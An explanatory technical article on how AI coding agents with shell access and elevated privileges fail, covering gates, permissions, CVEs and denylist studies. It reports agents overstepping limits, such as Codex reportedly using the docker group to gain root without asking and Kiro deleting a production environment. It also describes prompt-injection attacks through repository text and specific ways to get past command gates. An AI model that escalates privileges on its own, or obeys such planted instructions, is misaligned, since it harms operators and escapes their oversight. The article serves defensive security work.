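# Security failures of AI agents that run shell commands with elevated privileges

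## How an agent's shell command reaches the operating system

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that carries out the actions the model proposes. Many agents can run shell commands, the lines of text a person types into a terminal to list files, install software or restart a service. Programmers use these agents to write and test code, and administrators can use them to maintain servers. Some agents run on a schedule when nobody is watching. Some also have elevated privileges, meaning rights beyond those of an ordinary user account, so a bad command can destroy other people's files or give an attacker control of the machine.

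Most of the weaknesses in these agents are older than language models. Privileged programs have acted on the wrong file, or for the wrong person, for about as long as people have shared computers. An agent reintroduces these weaknesses in a program that writes its own commands, often after reading text written by strangers. Li (2026) counted 171 public security advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass the approval step in *ParseGap*, a study of how coding agents approve commands. Of these, 58 concerned ten widely used agents and 113 concerned a single open-source agent, OpenClaw. Such counts depend on how hard people look for flaws, so the OpenClaw figure may reflect the attention it attracted as much as its quality.

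### One command, from the model to the file

A language model by itself only produces text. To request a command, it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool (here, the shell) and gives its input. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs any tool calls in it and sends back the results, repeating this until the work is done. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of the decisions that harness builders face, treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". The command gate is the part of the harness that runs a proposed command, refuses it or refers it to a person for a decision. A gate commonly uses an allowlist of commands that run without approval and a denylist of commands that it blocks.

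Suppose the model proposes `gzip /var/log/shop/*.log`, which compresses a web shop's log files. The gate reads the text, finds `gzip` on the allowlist and lets the command through. The harness then passes the text to a shell, the program that turns command lines into running programs. Li examined eight coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe, and found that all eight pass the approved text to a shell. The gate and the shell therefore interpret the same line separately, and the gate's interpretation doesn't constrain the shell's.

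The shell processes a command in several steps before running it. GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page from the Bash manual, lists them in order. Bash first splits the text into words and operators, following the rules for quotation marks, and groups these into commands. It then replaces variables with their values and patterns such as `*.log` with the names of matching files. Next, it sets up any redirections, such as the `>` that sends output into a file, and removes them from the list of words. Finally, it executes the command. This order matters because the gate checks the command while it still contains the asterisk. The matching file names depend on what the directory holds when Bash expands the pattern, which is always some time after the approval.

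To start `gzip`, the shell makes a system call named `execve`. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to Ubuntu's manual page *execve*, the caller supplies the path of a program file, a list of strings that becomes the program's argument vector, and a second list that becomes its environment. Here the argument vector might hold three strings: `gzip`, `/var/log/shop/monday.log` and `/var/log/shop/tuesday.log`. The shell has already replaced the asterisk with file names, and it would also have removed any quotation marks. The kernel passes the strings to `gzip` without interpreting them, and `gzip` determines which are options and which are file names.

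Programs interpret their arguments differently, sometimes in ways that surprise even people who use them daily. Most users know that `uniq` prints a file without its repeated lines, but if it is given a second file name, it writes its output to that file. Li's running example is `uniq README.md /var/tmp/x`, proposed under a policy that allows inspection tools on the assumption that they only read. Six of the eight agents allowed the command, and it created a file. In Codex CLI, the same approval also switched off the sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions on what a process can read, write or contact, which would have blocked the write. Li points out that each component followed its specification. The gate matched a permitted name, the shell ran the text, and `uniq` wrote to the second file, as documented.

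In the last stage, `gzip` makes a system call to open each file by its path, and the kernel allows or denies the call based on the account the process runs under.

### Accounts, permissions and root

Every user account on a Linux machine has a numeric user ID. Every process (a running program with its own memory) carries an account's user ID and normally passes it on to any process it starts. A command that an agent runs therefore has the rights of the account the agent runs under, regardless of who came up with the command.

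Each file has an owner, a group and three sets of permission bits. According to the manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel applies the first set if the process's user ID matches the file's owner, the second if one of the process's groups matches the file's group, and the third otherwise. Each set has one bit for reading, one for writing and one for execution. On a directory, the execution bit grants permission to look up names inside it, and the write bit controls adding, renaming and removing entries.

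Root is the account with user ID 0, and these checks barely apply to it. Linux divides root's power into separate capabilities, and a process running as root ordinarily has the one that overrides file permission checks. The manual page mentions only one limit, which is that a file needs at least one execute bit before root can run it. If an agent's command names the wrong file in `/etc`, where the system keeps its configuration, the kernel normally refuses the change when the command comes from an ordinary account but allows it when the command comes from root.

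A process can also gain root's rights without starting as root. According to *sudo(8)*, the program `sudo` lets a permitted user run a command as root or as another user, within a policy the administrator sets. `sudo` relies on an older mechanism, the set-user-ID bit. When a program file has this bit, the kernel gives the process the effective user ID of the file's owner, whoever started it. An agent in an ordinary account with a permissive `sudo` policy therefore has elevated privileges too, though a list of running processes may not show it.

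### Paths, files and open descriptors

A file is stored data with an owner and permissions, and a path is the text that programs use to refer to it, such as `/var/log/shop/monday.log`. The kernel looks up the file again every time a program uses the path.

The kernel looks up a path one component at a time. It starts at the root directory if the path begins with a slash, and otherwise at the process's current working directory. For `/var/log/shop/passwd`, it finds `var`, looks inside it for `log`, and so on. If a component is a symbolic link, a directory entry that points to another path, the kernel follows it and continues from there. It follows up to 40 links in one lookup. If someone replaces `/var/log/shop` with a link to `/etc`, the unchanged path `/var/log/shop/passwd` now leads to `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of accounts. If the last component is a link, some system calls act on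 the link itself and others on its target.

When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that the program uses for all later reads and writes. According to *open(2)*, the descriptor keeps referring to the same open file even if the path is later removed or changed to lead to a different file. Two programs that open the same path a second apart may therefore get different files, so a harness that checks a path and then passes the path on may have checked a different file from the one the command opens. If the harness instead opens the file and checks it through the descriptor, the check applies to the file it has opened.

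### Environment variables and scheduled jobs

A program receives environment variables along with its arguments. These are strings of the form `NAME=value` that one process passes to the next, and they carry settings that never appear in the command text. For instance, `PATH` lists the directories in which the shell looks for programs, so the command `gzip` runs whichever `gzip` the shell finds first. People also keep passwords and access keys in environment variables for convenience. Goel (2026) points out in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* that any shell command an agent runs can then read them. A new program also inherits file descriptors, so a file that the parent process has open stays open in the new program unless the parent marked it to close.

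Cron is the standard Unix service for running commands on a schedule, which it reads from files called crontabs. According to *crontab(5)*, each user can have a crontab, and its commands run under that user's account, so commands in root's crontab run as root. They run in a sparser environment than commands typed at a terminal. On Debian, a widely used version of Linux, cron sets `SHELL` to `/usr/bin/sh` and takes `LOGNAME` and `HOME` from the account's entry in the system's list of users. The crontab's owner can override `SHELL` and `HOME`.

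Small differences of this kind can make a command delete the wrong files. An administrator might define a variable `LOGDIR` in a terminal session and test a command that deletes `$LOGDIR/*.gz`. Under cron the variable may not be set. A shell with default settings replaces an unset variable with nothing, so the command would delete `/*.gz`, which matches files in the root directory.

An agent running in headless mode has no interactive user to answer requests for approval. Joshi counts anything that starts work with no user present as one of six boundaries where untrusted input enters a harness. The other five are the model's own output, tool and web content, project files, extensions, and text from other agents.

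### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and the TOCTOU flaw

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as instructions. A model receives its operator's request, the contents of files and the output of commands as text. Developers train models to give the operator's words priority, but this training only makes them tend to do so. Goel gives the example of a comment in a code repository that tells the agent to forget its instructions and delete all files. In a small experiment, Goel built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and planted instructions in repository files. The agent behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs. We cannot estimate the rate for any product from ten runs of one purpose-built agent, but the runs show that the attack does not require a bug in the shell, the kernel or the tools.

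A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) takes the term from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had permission to write to that file although the user did not, and it had no way to specify that the file should be opened with the user's authority rather than its own. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it (Linux's capabilities, which split up root's powers, share only the name). An open file descriptor comes fairly close to such a token.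 An agent can be a confused deputy if the model acts on a stranger's instruction with the operator's authority, or if a tool it starts acts on a stranger's file name or link with that same authority.

In a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. *Race Conditions with -exec*, a page in GNU's manual for the file-search tool `find`, gives an example that applies to log maintenance. `find` selects a file under `/tmp` and starts `rm`, the delete command, with the file's path. Before `rm` acts, an attacker renames the directory that holds the file and puts a symbolic link to `/etc` in its place. `rm` follows the link and deletes the system's `passwd` file, because it cannot tell that this is not the file `find` selected. With an ordinary tool, the gap between selection and deletion may last a fraction of a second. If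 an agent lists files in one step and deletes them in the next, the gap lasts at least as long as a model request, and if a person has to approve the deletion, it lasts as long as that person takes.

### Who or what causes the harm

Three different things can go wrong, not all of them caused by attackers, and they need different defences.

A hostile local user or process already has some access to the machine, perhaps through an ordinary login or control of one badly written service. It can attack without sending the model any text, by creating files with awkward names, planting symbolic links or swapping a directory at the right moment. A model that follows its instructions perfectly does not prevent these attacks.

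An attacker who uses hostile content can work remotely and may have no account on the system. The agent only needs to read something the attacker wrote, such as a web page, a bug report or a line in a log. This attack is called prompt injection, and the damage depends on what the agent's account can do. The two kinds of attacker can overlap, since a code repository from a stranger may contain both persuasive text and symbolic links.

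An agent can also cause harm by its own mistake, without an attacker. Goel describes agents as "benign but fallible", able to misread a request or make some other error. In four of ten runs of the same experiment, the agent went beyond its task by using the shell where plain file tools would have done. Nothing broke, but a needlessly powerful tool makes the next error more damaging. Filtering for malicious text does not prevent these mistakes, whereas a less privileged account limits the damage from all three sources.

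The agent also undermines an assumption that older tools rely on. GNU's *Security Considerations for find* treats the command line as trusted, because it expresses what the user had in mind, and the contents of the file system as untrusted, because other people can change them. This division is sensible when a person types the command, but an agent writes the command after reading files, so untrusted contents can end up in the trusted command line.

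### A constructed example: nightly log maintenance

Later sections return to the following invented example. A small company has one Linux server that several people and services share. A web shop runs under an ordinary account named `shop`, which owns the directory `/var/log/shop` and writes its logs there. Every night at 2 a.m., root's crontab starts an agent in headless mode. Its standing instructions are to read the logs, summarise any errors, compress old logs, and delete those older than 30 days. The agent's command gate allows `ls`, `cat`, `find`, `gzip` and `rm` without approval, and there is no sandbox.

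On a normal night, the agent lists the directory, prints the recent logs with `cat`, compresses the older ones with `gzip`, and finishes with a `find` command that runs `rm` on each file past the limit. The table lists these steps in order and marks where a command's effect can differ from what was checked.

| Point in the run | What someone can check beforehand | What settles the effect |
|---|---|---|
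| Cron starts the agent | How the agent behaves when an administrator runs it by day | The environment under cron, and what the harness does when nobody can answer a question |
| The agent reads a log | That `cat` with a file name only prints the file | The text in the log, which can influence every later command |
| The gate approves a command | The gate's own reading of the text | The shell's reading of the same text |
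| The shell expands `*.log` | The pattern | The names in the directory at that moment |
| `gzip`, `find` or `rm` starts | The name of the program | Its arguments; `find`, for one, can delete files and start other programs |
| The program opens or deletes a file | Where the path led when the agent listed the directory | Where the path leads at the instant of the system call |

All three sources of harm are possible here. The web shop's logs record details that visitors' software sends, such as the address requested and the browser's name, so anyone on the internet can put text in front of the model. An intruder who takes over the `shop` account can rename subdirectories of `/var/log/shop` and replace them with links, because that account owns the directory. The agent may also get the date arithmetic wrong. In any of these cases, the kernel would refuse to delete `/etc/passwd` if the agent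 ran as `shop`, but it will carry out the deletion because the agent runs as root.

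## Choosing the account, its privileges and its environment

The company's nightly agent starts from root's crontab, so every command it runs has root's privileges. That saves work because almost nothing fails for lack of permission, but a single wrong path can damage any file on the server. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the usual advice against this in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under their principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies as much to an agent that misreads a date as to one that an attacker has misled.

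An agent's privileges are hard to count because it inherits many of them from the environment it runs in. Goel calls these inherited rights ambient authority. They include access keys, network access and the right to execute programs. A command uses this authority without naming it. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file through such authority. Ambient authority can also extend beyond the machine. In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent in a restricted container can start a deployment pipeline that runs with production credentials. The agent can then change production systems through the pipeline, although its container gives it no right to do so. Anyone assessing an account's privileges therefore has to include what other services will do at the account's request.

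### What one wrong command can reach

The table compares the usual choices on a shared Linux server.

| Account the agent runs under | What one wrong command can reach |
|---|---|
| A person's own login | Everything that person can read or change, including SSH keys and cloud tokens, and root's files too if `sudo` asks for no password |
| A dedicated unprivileged account | The agent's own files, whatever the server leaves open to all users, and the network |
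| A dedicated account with specific `sudo` rules | The same, plus everything the permitted programs can do with the arguments the rules accept |
| An account with individual Linux capabilities | Anything from one network port to every file on the machine, depending on the capability |
| Root | Every file, process and account on the machine, including the logs that would record the mistake |

Programmers usually run a coding agent under their own login, where it can do plenty of harm without root. Docker, which makes container software, describes a malicious script that used developers' own agents against them. The script looked for three agent programs and ran whichever it found, with options that skip approval. It instructed the agent to search the home directory, eight levels deep, for password files, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and not to use `sudo`, since a password prompt might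 have alerted the developer.

A login can also grant authority over remote systems. Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted the environment of a service called Cost Explorer in December 2025, according to a second-hand report from Docker. Kiro had the same full operator access as the engineer who started it.

Many programmers' accounts can also use `sudo`. Authensor (2026), a vendor of safety software for agents, describes how an agent running under such an account gets root access. When the agent needs to install a missing package or fix a permission error, it puts `sudo` in front of the command. The command runs as root without a prompt if the account needs no password for `sudo`, or if the person entered the password recently enough that `sudo` doesn't ask again.

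A dedicated account avoids most of this because it owns little. It can still read any file that other programs leave readable to everyone, which they sometimes do by mistake. AWS's *CVE-2026-11931* (2026), a public vulnerability record, describes one such mistake. Before version 0.11.133, Kiro on macOS and Linux could store its login token in a file with the permissions 0644. The final 4 let any account on the machine read the token. The correct setting, 0600, restricts the file to its owner.

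Linux capabilities can give a process only some of root's powers, but they divide those powers by type of operation, not by directory. The log job would need the capability that overrides file permission checks, which applies to every file on the server. A process with that capability can rewrite root's crontab and so gain the rest of root's powers. Capabilities suit jobs such as opening a network port below 1024, which Linux normally reserves for root.

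### Narrow grants that amount to root

A `sudo` rule that permits only one program can still give an agent full root access if that program can start others. `find` runs any command the caller puts after its `-exec` option, so an agent allowed to run `find` as root can run anything as root. Many text editors can open a shell, which runs as root if the editor does. Packages can contain scripts that run as root during installation, so an agent allowed to install any package can run any script as root.

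Wildcards in `sudo` rules can also grant too much. Suppose the company permits `/usr/bin/rm /var/log/shop/*`, intending to cover the files in one directory. Unlike the shell, `sudo` joins the arguments into one string and lets the asterisk match any characters, including spaces and slashes. The rule therefore accepts a second file name from anywhere on the system, or a path that starts in `/var/log/shop` and leaves it through `..`. An agent could write such a command innocently, for instance to delete old files in two directories. None of this depends on the bugs in `sudo`'s own argument parsing that a later section covers.

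Membership of a group can give a user root's rights without any `sudo` rule. Docker's background service normally runs as root, and members of the `docker` group can send it requests. *AI-Jail* (akitaonrails, 2026), a post about a sandbox for agents, shows an ordinary user in the group trying to read `/etc/shadow`, the file of password hashes, and being denied access by the kernel. The same user then uses Docker to start a container with the server's entire file system mounted inside it, and reads the file from there. A similar request to Docker opens a root shell on the server itself. Both requests use Docker as intended. The groups `lxd`, for another container system, and `disk`, which allows direct access to storage devices, are dangerous for similar reasons.

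Agents may find such routes unprompted. A commentary on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, discusses a user's report that OpenAI's Codex didn't have `sudo` and used the `docker` group to get around this without asking first. This is a single unconfirmed report, but any account in that group does have the access it describes.

### A fixed command for the nightly job

Of the nightly agent's tasks, only compression and deletion change anything in `/var/log/shop`, and neither needs root, because the `shop` account owns the directory. The company can create an account called `logagent` and give it read access to the logs through a group. Compression and deletion go into a short script, `/usr/local/sbin/tidy-shop-logs`:

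```
#!/bin/sh
PATH=/usr/bin:/bin
/usr/bin/find /var/log/shop -type f -name '*.gz' -mtime +30 -delete
/usr/bin/find /var/log/shop -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +1 -execdir /usr/bin/gzip {} \;
```

The script deletes compressed logs more than 30 days old and compresses plain logs that no program has changed for two days. Root owns the script and the directory that holds it, so neither `logagent` nor `shop` can alter or replace it. One `sudo` rule lets the agent run it:

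```
logagent ALL=(shop) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/sbin/tidy-shop-logs ""
```

This rule lets `logagent` run the script as `shop` without a password. The empty quotation marks mean that `logagent` can't pass the script any arguments. Without them, the rule would allow any arguments.

If the agent now misreads a date or follows an instruction hidden in a log, the most it can do through this rule is run the clean-up at the wrong time. Running the script as `shop` also makes swapped directories and links far less useful to an attacker. An intruder who controls `shop` might redirect the script, but only to files that `shop` could delete anyway. If the rule used `(root)`, an intruder who redirected the script could reach files anywhere on the server. The rule doesn't protect the contents of the logs, which the agent can still read and send over the network.

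The company loses some flexibility. The agent can no longer delete a three-day-old log that is filling the disk, keep an old one that records a break-in, or include a second log directory when the shop gets one. It can only report these cases in its summary for a person to handle. The script could accept an argument, such as the name of a log to keep, but someone would then have to write code to check it. The agent needs the `sudo` rule only if it has to decide whether or when the clean-up runs. If the clean-up is the same every night, cron can start the script from `shop`'s crontab instead.

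### What a process inherits when it starts

The script uses absolute paths and sets its own `PATH` because a program's behaviour also depends on the environment it inherits. If an attacker can write to a directory that comes early in `PATH`, calling `gzip` without its full path may run the attacker's program. A dot or an empty entry in `PATH` stands for the current directory, so an agent working in a log directory might run a program that an intruder left there.

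Other variables can make a trusted program run extra code. `LD_PRELOAD` names a library to load into each program as it starts, and `BASH_ENV` names a file that Bash executes before it runs a script. Linux restricts `LD_PRELOAD` for set-user-ID programs, and `sudo` removes most of the caller's variables by default. A job in root's crontab gets neither protection because it starts as root and never changes account. If the job loads variables from a file that other users can write to, those variables take effect with root's privileges.

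A smaller environment also exposes fewer secrets. In Goel's experiment, the agent obtained secrets from environment variables in all ten runs, but in none of ten after Goel removed the secrets from the environment. That drop was expected, since an agent cannot read what is absent, but the agent also still completed its task every time, so the task did not require the secrets. Filtering malicious text out of the agent's input worked less well, and in that scenario the agent still behaved unsafely in five of ten runs.

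A harness usually needs one secret, the key for its model provider. Moving the key from an environment variable to a file doesn't hide it from the agent's commands if they run under the same account as the harness, because they can read the file too. On Linux, they can normally also read the environment variables the harness started with through `/proc`, a directory where the kernel presents information about running processes. To keep the key from them, the harness has to run the agent's commands under a different account, or a separate service has to hold the key and add it to outgoing requests.

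### Settings that any user could write

A harness reads its configuration before the model receives any input, and the configuration can contain commands. Several agents support hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at events such as the start of a session. Anyone who can write the configuration can therefore run commands as the user who starts the agent.

CVE-2026-35603 was a flaw of this kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-35603 Detail*, versions before 2.1.75 on Windows loaded machine-wide settings from `C:\ProgramData\ClaudeCode` without checking who owned the directory. Claude Code's installer had not created that directory, and Windows lets ordinary users create directories inside `C:\ProgramData`.

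Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), of the security company Cymulate, found the attack and describe it in *CVE-2026-35603*. An ordinary user creates the missing directory and puts a settings file with a hook in it. When someone else on the machine starts Claude Code, the hook runs with that person's rights, so the attacker gains administrator rights if that person is an administrator. The hook runs again at every later start until someone removes the file. The model plays no part in the attack, so training it to resist prompt injection would not have helped.

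OSV's *GHSA-5cwg-9f6j-9jvx* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10 under version 3 of the standard severity scale and 5.4 under version 4. Both scores are for an attack in which the attacker already has an account on the machine and the victim starts the program. The flaw therefore matters little on a single-user laptop, but on a shared build server it could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

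Anthropic moved the settings to a directory under `C:\Program Files` that only administrators can write to. It emailed affected customers first, because the move would break existing installations. Kalendarov and colleagues found the same weakness in Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In Codex CLI, the planted file could also switch off the sandbox and all approval prompts. As of 17 June 2026, Cursor had gone five months without giving a verdict, OpenAI's bug bounty programme had reproduced the fault but had not committed to a fix, and Google had replied that it would update its documentation.

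The nightly agent could have the same problem on Linux. Many agents read project settings from the current directory. If the cron job changes to `/var/log/shop` before it starts such an agent, an intruder who controls `shop` can leave a settings file there with a hook in it and wait until 2 a.m. (Instructions that someone leaves for the model to read on a later run are a related danger, which a later section covers.)

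### Programs planted in a project directory

When a Windows program starts another by its bare name, Windows by default searches the current directory before the directories in `PATH`. A coding agent's current directory is often a copy of a stranger's code repository. The weakness is older than these agents. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that in 2020 a fault in Git Credential Manager Core meant a planted `git.exe` could run in place of the version-control program Git.

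*When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) found that GitHub's Copilot CLI, Gemini CLI and the Codex desktop app all ran a `git.exe` from the project directory, at startup or on opening the folder. Copilot CLI did so before it asked whether the user trusted the folder.

Cursor's command-line agent looked for a different program, `npx.exe`. The agent's file-writing tool converted encoded text into an executable without asking for approval, so an attacker's instruction in a project's README file could make the agent write `npx.exe` itself. Cursor ran that file when the user next restarted the agent and sent a prompt.

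A flaw in Cursor's desktop editor allowed a program in a repository to run without any action by a model. Researchers at the security firm Mindgard renamed the Windows Calculator `git.exe` and put it in the top directory of a repository (*Cursor 0day*, 2026). Cursor started it when they opened the project and then repeatedly started more copies. Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December 2025 and published it on 14 July 2026, after months of unanswered requests for an update. Three days later the flaw had an identifier, CVE-2026-63093. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates it 8.8 out of 10 on version 3 of the CVSS severity scale (*CVE-2026-63093*, 2026).

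Kiro had the same fault on Windows, in both its editor and its command-line version. In its 4 August advisory, *CVE-2026-18656 & CVE-2026-18657* (2026), AWS offers no workaround and directs users to upgrade to Kiro IDE 1.0.228 and Kiro CLI 2.10.0, which fix the fault.

An earlier flaw in Kiro led to the same result without a planted program. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), Kiro's file-writing tool could change files such as `.vscode/tasks.json`, which can list commands for the editor to run whenever someone opens the folder. Text that the agent read could therefore lead it to add a command that would run the next time someone opened the project. Kalendarov and colleagues point out that the user's decision to trust the folder gave no protection, because the user makes it once and the agent can rewrite the file afterwards. Since version 0.11, Kiro has asked for approval before changing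 such files.

### Whether these were flaws

The vendors disagreed about whether they were responsible for preventing attacks that use planted programs. OpenAI rejected the Codex report from Kalendarov and colleagues, arguing that anyone able to replace `git.exe` must already have access to the system. Cursor told the researchers that findings that require a malicious program "lack an attack vector". GitHub paid a bounty but lowered the severity to low. Google accepted the report as valid but had not released a patch by early June 2026. AWS treated the fault in Kiro as a vulnerability and fixed it.

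Cursor explained its position most fully in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). The company argued that an attack that needs a malicious repository generally falls outside its bounty programme, because customers choose which repositories to open. It added that the attack works only on Windows and only with a file of exactly the right name. Customers who expect hostile repositories can turn on Workspace Trust, which opens unfamiliar folders with automatic execution disabled.

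This argument has some merit, because many projects contain build scripts, and a programmer who builds a stranger's project runs that stranger's code anyway. But people also open projects just to read them, and copying a repository gives its author no access to the machine until something runs a file from it. OpenAI's reply assumed the attacker already had the access that the attack was meant to obtain. A trust prompt doesn't help either if the program searches for Git before showing it, as Copilot CLI did.

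In August 2026 Cursor changed its editor anyway. From version 3.13.25, the editor locates Git itself, runs it from a checked absolute path, and rejects any copy in the open folder. Replying in the company's forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, Cursor's staff confirmed that this changed the search itself and was separate from Workspace Trust. If a vendor can remove the danger by changing how its own program looks for Git, the case for leaving it to customers is weak.

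The dispute also limits what an operator can learn from advisories. The Hacker News checked all 33 that Cursor had published by 15 July 2026 and found none on this fault. A vendor that considers a fault out of scope may never announce it, so the absence of an advisory doesn't show that an agent searches for programs safely.

### Checks on the account and everything it inherits

An administrator can start by checking the account's privileges. On Linux, `id logagent` lists the groups the `logagent` account belongs to, and `sudo -l -U logagent`, run as root, lists the commands it may run through `sudo`. Membership in `docker`, `lxd`, `disk` or `sudo` deserves suspicion, as does any `sudo` rule that contains an asterisk, leaves the arguments open or permits a program that can start other programs.

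The administrator next checks who can change the files that the harness reads at startup. The tool `strace`, with the options `-f -e trace=%file`, records the paths that a process and its children try to use, including paths that don't exist. Missing paths matter because the attack on Claude Code began with a directory that nobody had created. For each existing path, `namei -l` prints the owner and permissions of every directory along it, since write access to any of them could let someone replace the file. If the agent runs as root, root should own every file and directory on these paths, and no other account should be able to write to them. A dedicated account can own its working files, but root should still own the settings so that the agent can't rewrite its own restrictions. For a missing path, the administrator can check the nearest existing parent directory, or create the missing directory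 and restrict it, as Kalendarov and colleagues recommend for Windows.

The same trace shows which programs the harness starts and where it finds them. A program called by its bare name usually appears as a series of failed attempts in successive directories. The remedy is to use an absolute path in the harness's settings where they allow one, and otherwise to limit `PATH` to directories that root owns. On Windows, Microsoft's Process Monitor records similar information, and Mindgard used it to observe Cursor running the planted file.

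For the environment, the command `env -i` starts a program with no inherited variables except those on its own command line:

```
env -i HOME=/var/lib/logagent PATH=/usr/bin:/bin /opt/agent/bin/agent
```

The program's path here is invented, and a real harness may need a few more variables. To see which variables reach the agent's shell commands, the administrator can have the agent run `env` and check the output for keys and passwords. This test should start from the agent's cron job, since a terminal session may supply different variables. The trace needs repeating after every harness update, because an update can add a settings file or a helper program.

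## Deciding which commands run without approval

A restricted account limits the damage a bad command can do, but the agent can still misuse the rights it has. An agent using the `logagent` account from the nightly example can read every shop log and send it to a stranger's server. The harness can use the command gate to stop such a command before it runs.

Gates use five main methods, often in combination. Denylists and allowlists are the simplest. The third method is to parse the line into a syntax tree, a structured description of its parts, so the gate can check each command against its lists. In the other two, a second language model or a person judges whether the command is acceptable.

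The shell interprets a command again after approval, so denylists, allowlists and parsers work only if they correctly predict what the shell will do. A model or person reviewing a command before it runs can also misread it. But neither needs a rule for every way of writing a command, because both can reject one whose purpose makes no sense for the task.

### Denylists and the commands they miss

A denylist rule such as `rm *` blocks any line that starts with `rm` and a space. But the shell removes quotation marks before it looks for the program, so `"rm" old.log` deletes the file without matching the rule. A denylist that compares raw text would need a rule for each such variation.

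A larger problem, which even perfect matching wouldn't solve, is that many programs can do the same thing. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a project whose denylist protects `.env` files, where programmers often keep passwords. The list blocks six programs that print a file, including `cat`, `head` and `grep`, but not `diff`, which prints the whole file if the user compares it with an empty one.

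Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They identified which of seven file operations, such as reading, deleting and changing permissions, each list tried to block. They then used a language model to generate other commands that might perform the same operations, and tested each command in a sandbox. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it failed to block at least one working alternative.

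Adding the missing commands to a blocklist is hardly practical. On a standard Debian system, lists meant to block reading needed 217 more entries on average to block it completely, and those meant to block deletion needed 54. Each newly installed program can increase these numbers.

Denylists tended to omit less common programs and programs with several uses. Developers may have left out the second group on purpose, because their projects needed those programs for ordinary work. Programs that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one. Programs whose short help page openly described an operation were far more likely to be working alternatives than programs whose page didn't mention it (40.1% against 5.7%), so hidden features were not the main cause of the omissions.

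Vendors' own lists have gaps too. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model checks commands. A user's allow rules can exempt some programs from this check, but not those on a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, such as Python and Bash. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard text-processing program that can start Bash. They reported this to Anthropic, which was still reviewing the report when they wrote. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that any such list will be incomplete.

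These figures are based on the assumption that an author who blocks one way of deleting files wants to block all of them. Some authors may only want to stop the most likely mistake, and an incomplete list can still be useful to them. But an attacker who can choose the command needs only one gap to get around the list. The true number of gaps is probably higher than the study found, since it was limited to alternatives the model could propose.

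### Allowlists, parsers and the OpenClaw faults

An allowlist requires approval for any command not on it, so nobody has to list every dangerous program. The approval check must still identify every program a line would start. A line can hold several commands, joined by operators such as `;` or `&&`. It can also contain a command substitution such as `$(date)`, which makes the shell run `date` and insert its output into the line. A check that examined only the first word would allow `ls; rm old.log` if `ls` were on the list.

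Better approval gates parse the whole command line. Many use tree-sitter-bash, an open-source parser for Bash, and check every command in the resulting tree. However, Bash has its own parser, and any difference between the two can cause the gate to miss a command.

OpenClaw had a fault of this kind. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, studied 470 advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 77 concerned the component that decides whether a command may run. (Li's count of 113 for OpenClaw covers a different period and uses a different classification.)

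The parser fault involved line continuation. When a line ends in a backslash, even inside double quotation marks, the shell removes the backslash and the line break and joins the line to the next one. A command substitution starts with `$(`. If an attacker put a line continuation between these two characters, the shell would rejoin them and run the command in the parentheses. OpenClaw's parser treated the backslash and line break as an ordinary escaped character, so it did not detect the substitution and would allow the line if the visible command was permitted, such as `echo`.

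OpenClaw's developers patched this fault in February 2026. Its gate now treats any command with a line continuation as one it can't parse. This approach, called failing closed, means the gate doesn't have to predict what the shell will do with the line.

OpenClaw's developers fixed two related faults within the same few days. One involved BusyBox, a single program that contains many smaller tools, including a shell, and uses its first argument to select which one to run. When a user chose to always allow a command, OpenClaw saved the path of the command's program. If the command ran BusyBox's shell, OpenClaw saved the path of BusyBox itself, so every later command through that shell ran without approval.

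The other fault was that OpenClaw compared only the full names of options, although GNU programs also accept unambiguous abbreviations of long options. Its rules for `sort` prohibited an option that makes `sort` start another program, but a shortened form of that option could pass the check. The corrected gate expands abbreviations before checking them and rejects options it doesn't recognise.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three faults to the assumption that a gate can identify a command from its text. OpenClaw is not unusual in this respect. *GuardFall*, a survey by the security company Adversa AI, found that ten of eleven open-source agents had an exploitable path from the model's command to the shell.

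### ParseGap's comparison of approval and execution

Li compared what the agent's checker approved with what the commands did when run. For each test command, ParseGap ran the unmodified checker and recorded whether it allowed the command. It separately ran the same text under Bash 5.2 in a container without network access, used `strace` to record every program that started, and compared files before and after. Li counted a violation when the checker had allowed a command whose effects broke the policy.

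The main policy was read-only and allowed 18 programs for inspecting files and the system, six read-only Git subcommands, and restricted forms of `find` and `sed`. Li kept only the 4,174 attack cases that had a forbidden effect when Bash ran them, so attacks that didn't work could not make a gate look better or worse.

The table shows three of the measurements for the eight agents, in versions from November 2026. The syntax cases use shell grammar to disguise a command. The argument cases use only permitted programs, but with arguments that make them write files or start other programs. The last column counts harmless read-only commands that the gate would not run without approval.

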